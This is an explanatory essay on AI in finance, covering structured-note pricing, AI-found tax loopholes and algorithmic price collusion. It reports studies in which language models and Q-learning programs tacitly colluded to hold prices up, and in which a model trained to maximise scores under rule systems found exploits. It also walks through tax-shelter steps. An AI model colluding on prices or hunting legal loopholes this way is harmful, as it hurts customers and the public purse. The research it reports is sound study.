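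A bank has many combinations to price when a client wants a structured note on a few shares with a good rate of interest. There are 19,600 ways to pick three shares from a list of 50, and each combination has its own price. Eric Michl, head of equity structuring at the Spanish bank BBVA, recalled in Structured Retail Products' *SRP Apac 2026 structured products distribution shifts towards personalised investing* that a trader used to manage perhaps 50 prices a day. At that rate, one trader would need 392 working days to price every combination. BBVA now uses cloud computing to produce hundreds of thousands of prices.

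BBVA's usual pricing models are slow because they account for unpredictable changes in the volatility of share prices. The bank has trained machine-learning models to approximate the results in milliseconds. An adviser can use these faster models to test thousands of baskets of shares, and the bank then checks the chosen basket with the traditional model. At 10 milliseconds each, testing all 19,600 combinations would take a little over three minutes.

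The final check with the traditional model matters because the fast model, like any approximation, is slightly wrong somewhere, and a search for the best offer among thousands tends to pick baskets where the error is in the client's favour. The check should catch those cases, but it won't catch mistakes that both models share, such as a poor estimate of how likely the shares are to fall together.

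A search can also match the request exactly and still serve the client badly. A "worst-of" note pays a high rate when its shares are volatile and tend to move separately, because one of them is then more likely to fall through the barrier. A tool set to find the highest rate would therefore tend to pick the riskiest baskets. FINRA is now reviewing sales of this kind of note. BBVA has not said what its advisers search for.

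Other banks' accounts are less precise. Rishad Schaefer, who runs equity sales and structuring in Asia for the French bank Crédit Agricole CIB, said in Structured Retail Products' *Cacib bets on payoff innovation in Apac* that banks' trading desks and private banks are adopting AI tools for structuring and pricing. He said these tools allow more personalized payoffs, but he credited outside pricing platforms, rather than AI, with reducing average sizes and cutting the time between design and distribution from days to hours. J.P. Morgan, the investment-banking business of JPMorgan Chase, has also said that AI is starting to appear in complex structured products.

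Much of the growth in pricing comes from ordinary automation. Goldman Sachs processes thousands of quotes a day and files documents with the SEC about 80% more often than a year earlier, according to Structured Retail Products' *SRP weekly on a high*, which mentions automated pricing. Minimum trade sizes in Asia have fallen with this kind of automation. Dickson Man of the Swiss firm Leonteq said on the same panel as Michl that they had dropped from about $200,000 to $100,000, with some trades at $50,000. He said the remaining limit is often how much time the bank's client advisers have.

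Software sellers want to remove that limit as well. Asian Private Banker's *In structured products, FinIQ wants AI to say “this is the trade”* reports that one vendor wants AI to pick the note for a client. Only clients' results over several years could show whether the tool picks well. A speaker from the Swiss exchange group SIX told the panel that most of the volume is still in standard autocallables and reverse convertibles, another common type of note.

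### Inventing a new instrument

The consulting firm Grid Dynamics claims that generative AI "further expands product innovation by creating new payoff formulas", but names no product that a bank has issued using such a formula. No bank has publicly credited AI with inventing a new kind of instrument that the bank then sold.

Recent inventions in this market do have known origins. Risk.net's award article *Structured products house of the year* describes three new payoffs from the French bank BNP Paribas. The bank issued more than $2 billion of the first, the *catapult*, in 2025. It repays early with interest if an index is above a set level after one year. If the index is lower, the buyer still receives the interest, and the note then typically pays 150% of any later rise and gives some protection against a fall. The *magnet* is a worst-of note whose early-repayment level drops each month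 in line with the weakest share, which makes early repayment more likely. The *Falcon* sets a separate barrier for each share.

The bank's managers explain these designs by what clients wanted and don't mention AI designing them. The article does describe language models that read descriptions of companies that had borrowed from BNP Paribas and sorted the companies by industry, so that the bank could issue bonds tied to lending in ten strategic sectors. Someone outside the bank can audit that sorting.

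Banks have little reason to publish how they arrive at a design, so an AI system may have suggested a payoff that a human structurer then took credit for. It is also hard to separate choosing a design from inventing one. A catapult combines two existing types of note, and a program searching combinations of known features for a better rate could produce something similar. Bankers arrived at the CDO-squared in much the same way, by applying the CDO structure to CDOs themselves.

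## Can AI find gaps in the law and set up entities to use them?

A program that searches combinations of contract features for a better rate could also search for combinations that the law treats leniently. Lawyers and bankers have long done this by hand. Researchers have tested AI's ability to do it mainly in tax law, where the rules are public and the value of a gap is easy to calculate.

### How a loss changes hands

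Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* compares the tax code to a computer program that calculates the tax owed on a year's finances, and loopholes to bugs in that program. Taxpayers use a loophole when they arrange their finances to comply with the wording of a rule while defeating the purpose for which the legislature wrote it.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, begin their collection of past shelters with a foreign investor who owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The investor pays no US tax, so the $80 loss is useless as a deduction. An American with a large income could use it, but the investor can't simply give it away, because someone who receives a gift may not deduct a fall in value that happened before the gift. Other clauses of the tax code leave a way round:

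- The investor transfers the asset to a trust in a way that doesn't count as a gift, and the trust takes over the original cost of $100.
- The American receives a power to claim the contents of a sub-trust that holds the asset. The code treats a person with such a power as the owner.
- The trust sells the asset for $20, and the American reports a loss of $80.

At a tax rate of 35% the deduction saves $28, which is more than the asset is worth. The investor still has rights worth $20, and the American has lost nothing. Each clause is reasonable by itself. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, put a very similar scheme on its list of abusive transactions in 2008.

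### Shelter Check

In *Shelter Check* (2022), the same three researchers, Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, had proposed that governments use AI to find such schemes before taxpayers did. The system would read the law and need no taxpayer data, and Congress or the Treasury could then close the gaps. *Shelter Check* warns that if large accounting or law firms built the tool first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury". Holzenberger said in Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023) that even a system worse than a human lawyer would be useful, because it could read more law than people could in a lifetime.

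The researchers also suggested making AI-found strategies reportable to the tax authorities. That would be hard to enforce, since a taxpayer could say that a lawyer thought of the scheme.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues say tax-minimisation schemes cost more than $600 billion a year. The IRS figure they rely on appears to cover all unpaid tax, including tax on income that people don't report, so schemes based on clever readings of the law must cost much less.

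### Old shelters and one new one

To test the idea, the team wrote out 36 known US strategies step by step, 29 of them from the IRS's public list. Writing out each one took a tax expert at least nine hours. The team gave AI models only the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 that an expert judged workable, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

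The models were worse at rejecting bad ideas. The team changed one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer work, then asked newer models whether the result was viable, meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable basis for trying it. OpenAI's o3 rated 12 of the 36 broken strategies as viable, and Claude 4 rated 20 as viable. If a third of an AI system's proposals work, and a checking model passes all of those plus a third of the rest, then 40% of the proposals that reach tax officials would not work, and each may take hours to study.

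One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which is an investment pool run by a bank, and a *straddle*, a pair of derivatives in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose one side gains $100 and the other loses $100. The taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing side, so the taxpayer takes $90 of the loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%. The fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer takes $10 of the gain. The taxpayer reports a net loss of $80, even though the straddle broke even. The other investors have to report the matching gain, so the scheme saves money only if they owe little tax.

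The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no trace of this strategy. Their expert gave it the top grade, but their later article calls it "probably a loser in court" (excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, 2026). A taxpayer might still try it and hope that nobody audits the return.

### Applying the law and breaking it

AI has become good at applying known rules, which is easier than finding gaps in them. In mid-2025, the best models got fewer than a third of simplified tax returns right in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test from the software company Column Tax. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) used a narrower task, giving six models 91 short cases and the relevant US statute. The best model, GPT-5 mini, came within 10% of the correct tax in 96.7% of cases and within 1% in 87.9%.

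Sadowski and Chudziak then added a contradiction to the facts, for instance that a couple filed both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models still gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. The same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked to check the facts instead of computing the tax. It is therefore safer to run the check as a separate step.

Spotting a flaw in the statute itself is much harder. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested six models, all from the first half of 2025, on real legislation that lawyers had altered so that it still looked sound but no longer worked. In one case, the lawyers narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it should have forbidden. The best model scored 10%, with a margin of error of 13.5 points, so even its score isn't clearly above zero.

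Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real rule systems as simulations, leaving out the repairs that authorities had later made. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, to score as highly as it could under each system, without asking it to find loopholes. Whenever the model found an exploit, the program added a rule against it and training continued. On average, the model's strategies matched 61.25% of the real repairs, with 80% for a simulation of international tax avoidance and 40% for one of an SEC rule on insider trading.

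Much of this probably came from the model's original training data, since the loopholes had been in the news and repeated samples from the model before the additional training already matched 53.75% of the repairs. Of the strategies the model found after that training, 12.8% matched no known repair. These could be new, but an AI judge, not a lawyer, rated their feasibility.

More worryingly, models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. A bank that asks for the structure with the lowest tax and capital charges is making the second kind of request, and may not think of it as looking for a loophole.

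The newest claim is about German law. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number" of gaps that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded. They published only the ones they thought harmless. AI has now found apparently new gaps in at least two legal systems, but no court is known to have accepted one.

### A company with no members

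Many schemes need a separate legal person to hold assets or debts, as Enron's did. Software can't own property in its own name, but a company can. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law already lets software control one. His route uses a *limited liability company* (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like in a private agreement:

- A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
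- The agreement commits the LLC to act as a particular program decides.
- The person resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

A model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default that the LLC's operating agreement can override. On that reading, a program could run an LLC that has no members, and the company could own property, sign contracts and sue even though nobody had granted the program any rights.

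Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in 2018 that such "algorithmic entities" would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. He doubted that any government could stop them, because American states did not know who controlled the companies they chartered, companies could easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions competed for their business.

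Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, disputed Bayern's reading the same year. He argued that LLC statutes, read as legislatures intended, do not allow a company run by nobody. The wording of the statutes also varies by state. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, dissolves an LLC without members unless a new member joins, and it requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. No court is known to have upheld a company deliberately left without members.

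The dispute may matter less than it seems, because someone who wants software to run a company can already legally remain its only member and approve whatever the software recommends. From outside, such a company looks like any other small company.

### State laws on autonomous organisations and AI

In 2021 Wyoming passed the first US law written for *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs). A DAO is a group whose members pool money and vote through a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), and programs carry out its decisions. Under the Wyoming law, a DAO can register as an LLC and let the programs manage it, as long as someone can update them. A DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year must dissolve. Tennessee followed in 2022 and Utah in 2023. A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, offers a different legal form to non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members.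 All these laws give legal standing to the organisation without making its software a legal person.

Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah passed its own ban in 2024. These bans don't affect Bayern's route, because the legal person there is the company. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025 would come closer to blocking that route by also barring AI systems from serving as a company's director or manager.

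### Who is behind the company?

Entities that are cheap to set up make supervision harder even when people control them. Wyoming charges $100 to form an LLC. Suppose a trader splits $100 million of exposure equally among 50 companies, and the law requires a company to report only exposure above $5 million. None of the companies has to report, and a supervisor can see the total only by learning that all 50 have the same owner. If ownership runs through five companies in five countries, and each request for records takes three months, finding the owner takes 15 months, while forming a replacement company takes about a day. People could do this before AI, but the cost of preparing accounts, bank forms and tax filings for 50 companies used to discourage most of them.

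Ownership thresholds have a similar weakness. According to *can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Chinese technology company Huawei created numerous entities to get around US export controls. When officials extended the controls to companies at least half-owned by a firm on the restricted list, shell companies appeared in which the restricted firm's stake was 49.9%. Officials then told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

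Starting in 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required an estimated 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The rule now covers only foreign companies registered to do business in the country, and they don't have to name American owners. LoPucki's complaint that the authorities don't know who controls American companies is largely true again, though banks still have to ask their own customers.

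European Union countries keep ownership registers, generally with a 25% threshold. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access on privacy grounds. Supervisors and tax authorities kept their access, and rules adopted in 2024 open the registers to journalists and others who can show a legitimate interest. A common EU regulation on who counts as an owner applies from July 2027. Britain's register is still public, and since November 2025 new company directors there have had to verify their identity. A supervisor could learn from such a register that one person owns all 50 of the trader's companies, but not that a program makes their decisions.

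### Substance over form

Courts have long been able to rule against people who follow the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares worth about $133,000. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. Instead she formed a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it six days later, which on paper was a tax-free reorganisation. She sold the shares and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, taxed at a lower rate. The US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute's steps, but ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

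Securities law has a similar doctrine. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that a Florida company selling strips of orange grove, along with contracts to tend them, was really selling investments and had to follow securities rules.

Congress wrote a version of the tax doctrine into statute in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. The trust scheme would very probably fail because it did little besides move a deduction. Many countries also have *general anti-avoidance rules*, which let courts recalculate the tax to cancel a scheme's benefit. None of these rules requires legislators to have foreseen the scheme, so one that an AI system invents gets no extra protection from being new.

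The weak point is detection, because a court can strike down only the schemes that reach it. The American penalty for an undisclosed transaction without economic substance is 40% of the unpaid tax. A taxpayer who saves $28 and then loses has to repay the $28 and add $11.20. Leaving out interest and fees:

- break-even chance that the IRS finds the scheme and wins = 28 / (28 + 11.20) = about 71%.

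If the chance is any lower, a taxpayer who cares only about money gains by trying. The problem gets worse when many people try. The LessWrong post argues that vague standards suit rare cases that judges can take one at a time, but that many people with their own AI-made workarounds could keep using them for weeks while courts considered each one.

AI may also change how investigators prove purpose. Tax law often considers the taxpayer's purpose, much as criminal law does (Speck, 2026, in *SSRN Review & Roundup*). If a program proposes a structure and a manager approves it because it is cheap, there may be no e-mails in which lawyers discuss the tax advantage. But there may be a log of exactly what the manager asked the program to find, and an investigator with the power to demand that log could learn more from it than from e-mails.

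## What happens when algorithms set the prices?

Tax authorities can attack a scheme because of its purpose, but authorities enforcing *antitrust* law, which forbids cartels, usually need to prove that sellers agreed to keep prices high. They do this with e-mails, records of meetings or a participant's testimony. Sellers who arrive at high prices without an agreement, a practice known as *tacit collusion*, have usually broken no law. In early laboratory games, people often colluded tacitly in markets with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, so this gap in the law seemed tolerable. Pricing software may be better at tacit collusion than people are.

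### Keeping a price up without talking

Economists often study this in a simple simulated market. Suppose two sellers offer similar products to 100 possible customers in each round, and each unit costs them $1. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, but some stay with the dearer one. The profits per round are:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
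| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.0 | $20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that point neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. Customers would then pay about 30% more, and the number who buy nothing would rise from 6 to 27.

At $1.92 each seller is tempted to undercut the other. Suppose both charge $1.92, but if either cuts its price, both charge $1.47 for one round and then return to $1.92. A seller that cuts to $1.66 earns $41.0 in that round and $22.3 in the next, or about $63 in total, compared with about $67 if it had kept its price at $1.92. The cut is more profitable only if the seller values a dollar in the next round at less than about 63 cents now. The sellers don't need to communicate, but each must be able to see the other's price and respond to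 it.

### Learning by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy in this market. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates and updates one entry after each move. Each entry was an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a particular price after a particular pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs were not instructed to cooperate. They chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to those that had been most profitable.

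The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

- profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learned. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85%, which would give each seller in the table about $32 a round.

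High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. When the researchers made the programs care much less about future profit, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that. Both results suggest that punishment kept the prices up.

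In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds of practice before their behaviour stabilised, which would take eight years at one price every five minutes. Few shops could afford to experiment for that long, although profits started to rise much earlier.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that practice, because they have already been trained on a great deal of writing about prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the same market for runs of 300 rounds. In each round the model received its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous round. Prices ended up above the competitive level, although the instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars.

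Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated the goal of long-run profit, the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the average price was $1.69. The team then told the model to prefer early profit to late profit, which should weaken the threat of punishment, but the average price hardly changed.

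The researchers used the model's written plans to test what was driving its prices. They rewound sessions to an earlier round, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose prices again. It chose substantially higher ones, so the concern about price wars expressed in its plans was at least part of the cause.

In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level. Profits rose to $27.19 per seller. Each would have earned about $32.50 if both had charged $1.79 in every round, so prices must have varied a good deal between sessions or sellers. In separate work in 2025, Fish and co-authors found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

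These sellers could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. That kind of collusion would be easier to prosecute, because the messages would be evidence of an agreement.

### AI traders

Similar behaviour can appear in auctions, which governments use to sell bonds. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have left them almost no profit. Agents that were reminded that lower bids bring higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value. Those reminded that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

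Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) simulated speculators who trade on private information and use Q-learning to decide how much to buy or sell. These programs also sustained profits above the competitive level, in two ways. In some markets, each program traded cautiously and responded to a suspicious price movement by trading aggressively, much as a seller punishes a rival's price cut. In others, programs stopped trading aggressively after unlucky losses, so all of them held back without any threat of punishment, and a regulator looking for punishment would miss this behavior.

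Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, since at ten rounds a second, 850,000 rounds take about a day. However, Calvano and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently in these markets and traders usually have less power over prices.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report price changes to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models as sellers, reports their finding that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

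If the software had merely been better at judging demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern suggests weaker competition. It doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and a program can raise prices without learning anything. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will match the cut at once.

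Evidence from other industries is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing, but those companies may also differ from others in many ways.

### Do the results survive realistic differences?

Critics of the early simulations objected that real sellers are rarely identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model. They varied how far ahead the sellers looked, what they could see, which method they used and how many there were:

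| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

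Most differences between the sellers more than halved the effect, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The surprising result for three sellers may be partly arithmetic, because a third seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves the same actual price further above it. With five sellers, the effect nearly disappeared.

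In other experiments, collusion was harder to break. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs still achieved a profit gain of 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price.

The danger is probably greatest where a few sellers use similar software and can see each other's prices. Those conditions may become common if many businesses rent their models from the same few AI companies. Regulators can watch for them, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would make sellers' pricing objectives more alike.

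### RealPage

The largest legal fight over pricing software concerns rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for vacant apartments every day. Landlords don't have to follow the recommendations, as Fortune (2025) notes, but the US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. Sharing data this way is more familiar than tacit collusion, and investigators could trace the flow of data. They couldn't do that with two separate programs that only watch each other's prices.

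In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a judge's approval. RealPage would have to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
- stop modelling geographic effects for areas smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
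- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. The limits on data make sense given the two-seller example, because a program can't respond to a rent cut it doesn't detect. But the limits cover only confidential data, so software could still track the many rents that landlords advertise publicly.

A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in a separate case that renters brought against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are pursuing their own claims and argue that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage doesn't end them (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia's case was due to reach a jury in March 2027, but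 a judge has cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### Court rulings and new state laws

Courts that have ruled on algorithmic pricing have tended to favour defendants, according to *2026 Insights* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Skadden. In August 2025, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by customers of Las Vegas hotels, ruling that the hotels' licensing of the same pricing software was not enough to support it. By then the customers no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they didn't claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

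New York and California changed their laws in October 2025. New York's law bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. It took effect that December, after RealPage sued to block it on free-speech grounds.

California's law, in effect since January 2026, applies to all industries. It bars businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from pressuring others into adopting the price an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

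Neither law clearly covers the sellers in the experiments. Two shops that used the same language model might count as sharing an algorithm in California, but a court would still need to find an agreement or pressure. The owners might not know what their software was doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said it would not. They quote a Justice Department official who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

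### A separate price for each customer

Software can also use personal data to quote each customer a different price. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their data to set a price. The notice doesn't show what anyone else paid. If every customer sees a different price, a regulator has no public price to inspect, so it has to demand the seller's records or send test shoppers with different profiles.

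Buyers of bespoke financial contracts have long faced the same difficulty. The bank's estimate of value on the cover of the JPMorgan note helps because buyers and regulators can compare it with the price. Private prices may make tacit collusion harder, since sellers can't punish a rival's discount if they don't see it. But they let a seller charge more to customers who are less likely to shop around.

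### Testing software by its results

A regulator can examine pricing software without knowing how it works. The simplest method is to compare profit margins before and after sellers adopt the software, as Assad and colleagues did. This requires cost data, because whether a price is competitive depends on costs. In the two-seller market, $1.79 is well above the competitive price if each unit costs $1, but it is the competitive price if each unit costs about $1.37.

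A stronger test is to make one program cut its price and watch whether the others punish the cut. Calvano and colleagues propose that agencies and courts demand the programs and run them in a simulation of the industry, which nobody can do with human managers. An examiner could run this test without understanding the code, just as one could check whether Knight Capital's limit could stop an order.

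The examiner would need the programs of all the main sellers, because programs learn to coordinate with particular rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but a short test against a new partner could still make a harmful program look competitive. With language models, the examiner would also need the exact model version and instructions, since a few words in the instructions can change the price.

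Researchers disagree about what such tests should detect. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only if a system of rewards and punishments sustains them. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices hurt customers whatever the cause, and that measuring results is the only feasible approach while the models remain opaque. Their standard is better for finding harm and would catch the traders that hold back without any threat. Courts, however, still generally require an agreement, so a regulator could prove that two programs were keeping prices 22% above the competitive level and have no grounds to fine either seller.

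## Will AI make contracts more complex or less?

Pricing software can raise prices without anyone planning it, and AI could similarly make finance more complicated by making contracts easier to design. But AI also reduces the work of reading contracts, and it can write simple ones as easily as elaborate ones. The outcome depends largely on who gains from complexity, which economists have measured in some detail.

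### What cheaper design makes worth selling

A bank profits from a bespoke instrument when:

- margin × size > design cost.

The margin is the share of the sale that the bank keeps after costs that grow with the sale, such as commissions. The design cost is what the bank spends on lawyers, pricing and documents regardless of how much it sells. At a margin of 2% and a design cost of $20,000, the smallest sale worth making is $1 million. If AI cuts the design cost to $1,000, that minimum falls to $50,000. At the same margin, legal fees of about $2,100 a note, the figure that Strasser's estimate implied, would alone make any sale below $105,000 unprofitable.

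The number of new instruments depends on how many clients want the smaller sizes. Suppose halving the minimum size doubles the number of willing clients, and the largest client wants $100 million. Lowering the minimum from $1 million to $50,000 would then give supervisors about 20 times as many instruments to read, but only about 65% more money would be invested.

Careful reading would also become too expensive for small notes unless its cost falls too. An eight-hour review at $100 an hour costs $800, which is 4% of the bank's $20,000 margin on a $1 million note but 80% of its $1,000 margin on a $50,000 note.

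Long before language models, cheap issuance led banks to sell very small issues in large numbers, and these were mostly near-identical contracts. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) reports that European banks issued 825,063 highly standardised products between 2002 and 2010, mainly in Germany, with average sales of €20,000. At a 2% margin, the average product would have earned €400. Banks issued far fewer individually designed products, which had average sales of €8.8 million or more, depending on which of the study's figures is used.

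### Who gains from a complicated formula?

The cost model shows when a bank can afford a new design, but not why it would choose a confusing one. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) presents a model in which complexity lets sellers charge more by stopping some customers from finding out who is cheapest. When more sellers enter the market in this model, they tend to add complexity instead of making their prices clearer.

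More competition can give a seller more reason to make prices hard to compare. Suppose some customers compare every price and buy from the cheapest seller, while the rest choose a seller at random. With one rival, a seller charging the median price is the cheapest half the time and also gets half of the random customers, so it has no preference between the two kinds of customer. With nine rivals, it is the cheapest only about once in 500 times but still gets a tenth of the random customers, so it wants as few people as possible to compare prices. In a market of ten sellers, a seller gains from clear pricing only if its price is lower than about 77% of the prices sellers usually charge.

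Carlin's result is theoretical, but Célérier and Vallée tested related ideas on 53,541 products that banks sold to households in 16 European countries. Their software read a short description of each payoff formula and counted its features, such as a cap on gains or a barrier below which the buyer bears losses. The average product had 2.5 features, and the most complicated had seven.

One product in their data, Jayanne 4, raised more than €2 billion for the French bank Crédit Agricole in 2007. It ran for eight years and was tied to four share indices. It credited buyers with 5% for each of the first three years, then 5% for each later year in which the weakest index was no lower than at the start. Buyers would receive the larger of two amounts, the total of those credits or the average gain on the four indices. In 2015 they got their money back plus 16%, or less than 2% a year. The formula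 guaranteed 15%, so the index conditions added one percentage point.

Across the whole set, after allowing for differences such as the year and the type of asset, each additional feature went with:

- an advertised best-case return 0.29 percentage points a year higher;
- a hidden markup for the bank 0.34 points a year higher;
- an actual return to the buyer about 0.4 points a year lower.

The return figure comes from the study's table, while its text gives a drop of 0.58 points. The markup figure is based on only 141 products, all tied to the same share index and issued in two months. Still, the average hidden markup was 0.76% a year, so an extra feature was associated with an increase of nearly half that amount. Banks' disclosed fees showed no such link with complexity.

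Customers' particular needs seem unlikely to explain the complexity. A household might accept a cap on its gains in return for protection against losses, but the most complicated products came from savings banks, whose customers mostly had low or middle incomes, and it would be odd if those customers had the most intricate needs. Banks also added complexity when interest rates fell and an attractive headline return became harder to offer. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), the published version of the research, describes complexity as a by-product of catering to customers who want high returns. On that reading, banks may not have meant to confuse their customers, but the customers still did worse.

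*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024), a study of 28,000 American products issued between 2006 and 2015, provides stronger evidence that buyers misjudge these products. It describes two that the same bank issued on the same day, tied to the same share. The simpler one advertised 9.5% interest and protection against a fall of up to 20%. The other advertised 18% and 35%, which looks better on both counts, but its protection disappeared if the share price fell more than 35% on any day before the end. If the share finished 40% down, buyers would lose about 20% of their investment in the simpler product and 40% in the other, before interest.

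On average, extra conditions like this one raised the advertised return by 11 percentage points without raising what buyers earned. Buyers paid an extra 0.35 to 0.60 points for each point of advertised return. Vokata estimates that this mistake cost them $1.6 billion over ten years.

Vokata also found that buyers responded to the advertised rate on the front page rather than to what they were getting. Banks usually fix advertised rates before a product goes on sale. When the conditions became more expensive for banks to provide before the rates were fixed, advertised rates dropped and people bought less. When the same change came after the rates were fixed, sales were unaffected.

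Experience seems to protect some buyers. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) studied 43,223 products sold in Brazil. Complex ones returned 3.5% less on average, but the losses fell mainly on people who had never traded shares or derivatives. Products sold through independent brokers, who choose among several banks' offers, did better than those that banks sold directly. All of the products used one of 28 standard payoff types, so complexity can hurt buyers even when the payoff design isn't new. Similarly, professional buyers of American mortgage securities before 2008 earned no extra yield for the additional risk in complex deals.

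### Detail that helps both sides

A longer contract can also be better. A building contract that says who pays if the ground is contaminated is more complicated than one that doesn't, but it may prevent a lawsuit. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves such cases open or treats different outcomes alike. Most contracts are incomplete, including very large ones that rely on phrases like "best efforts".

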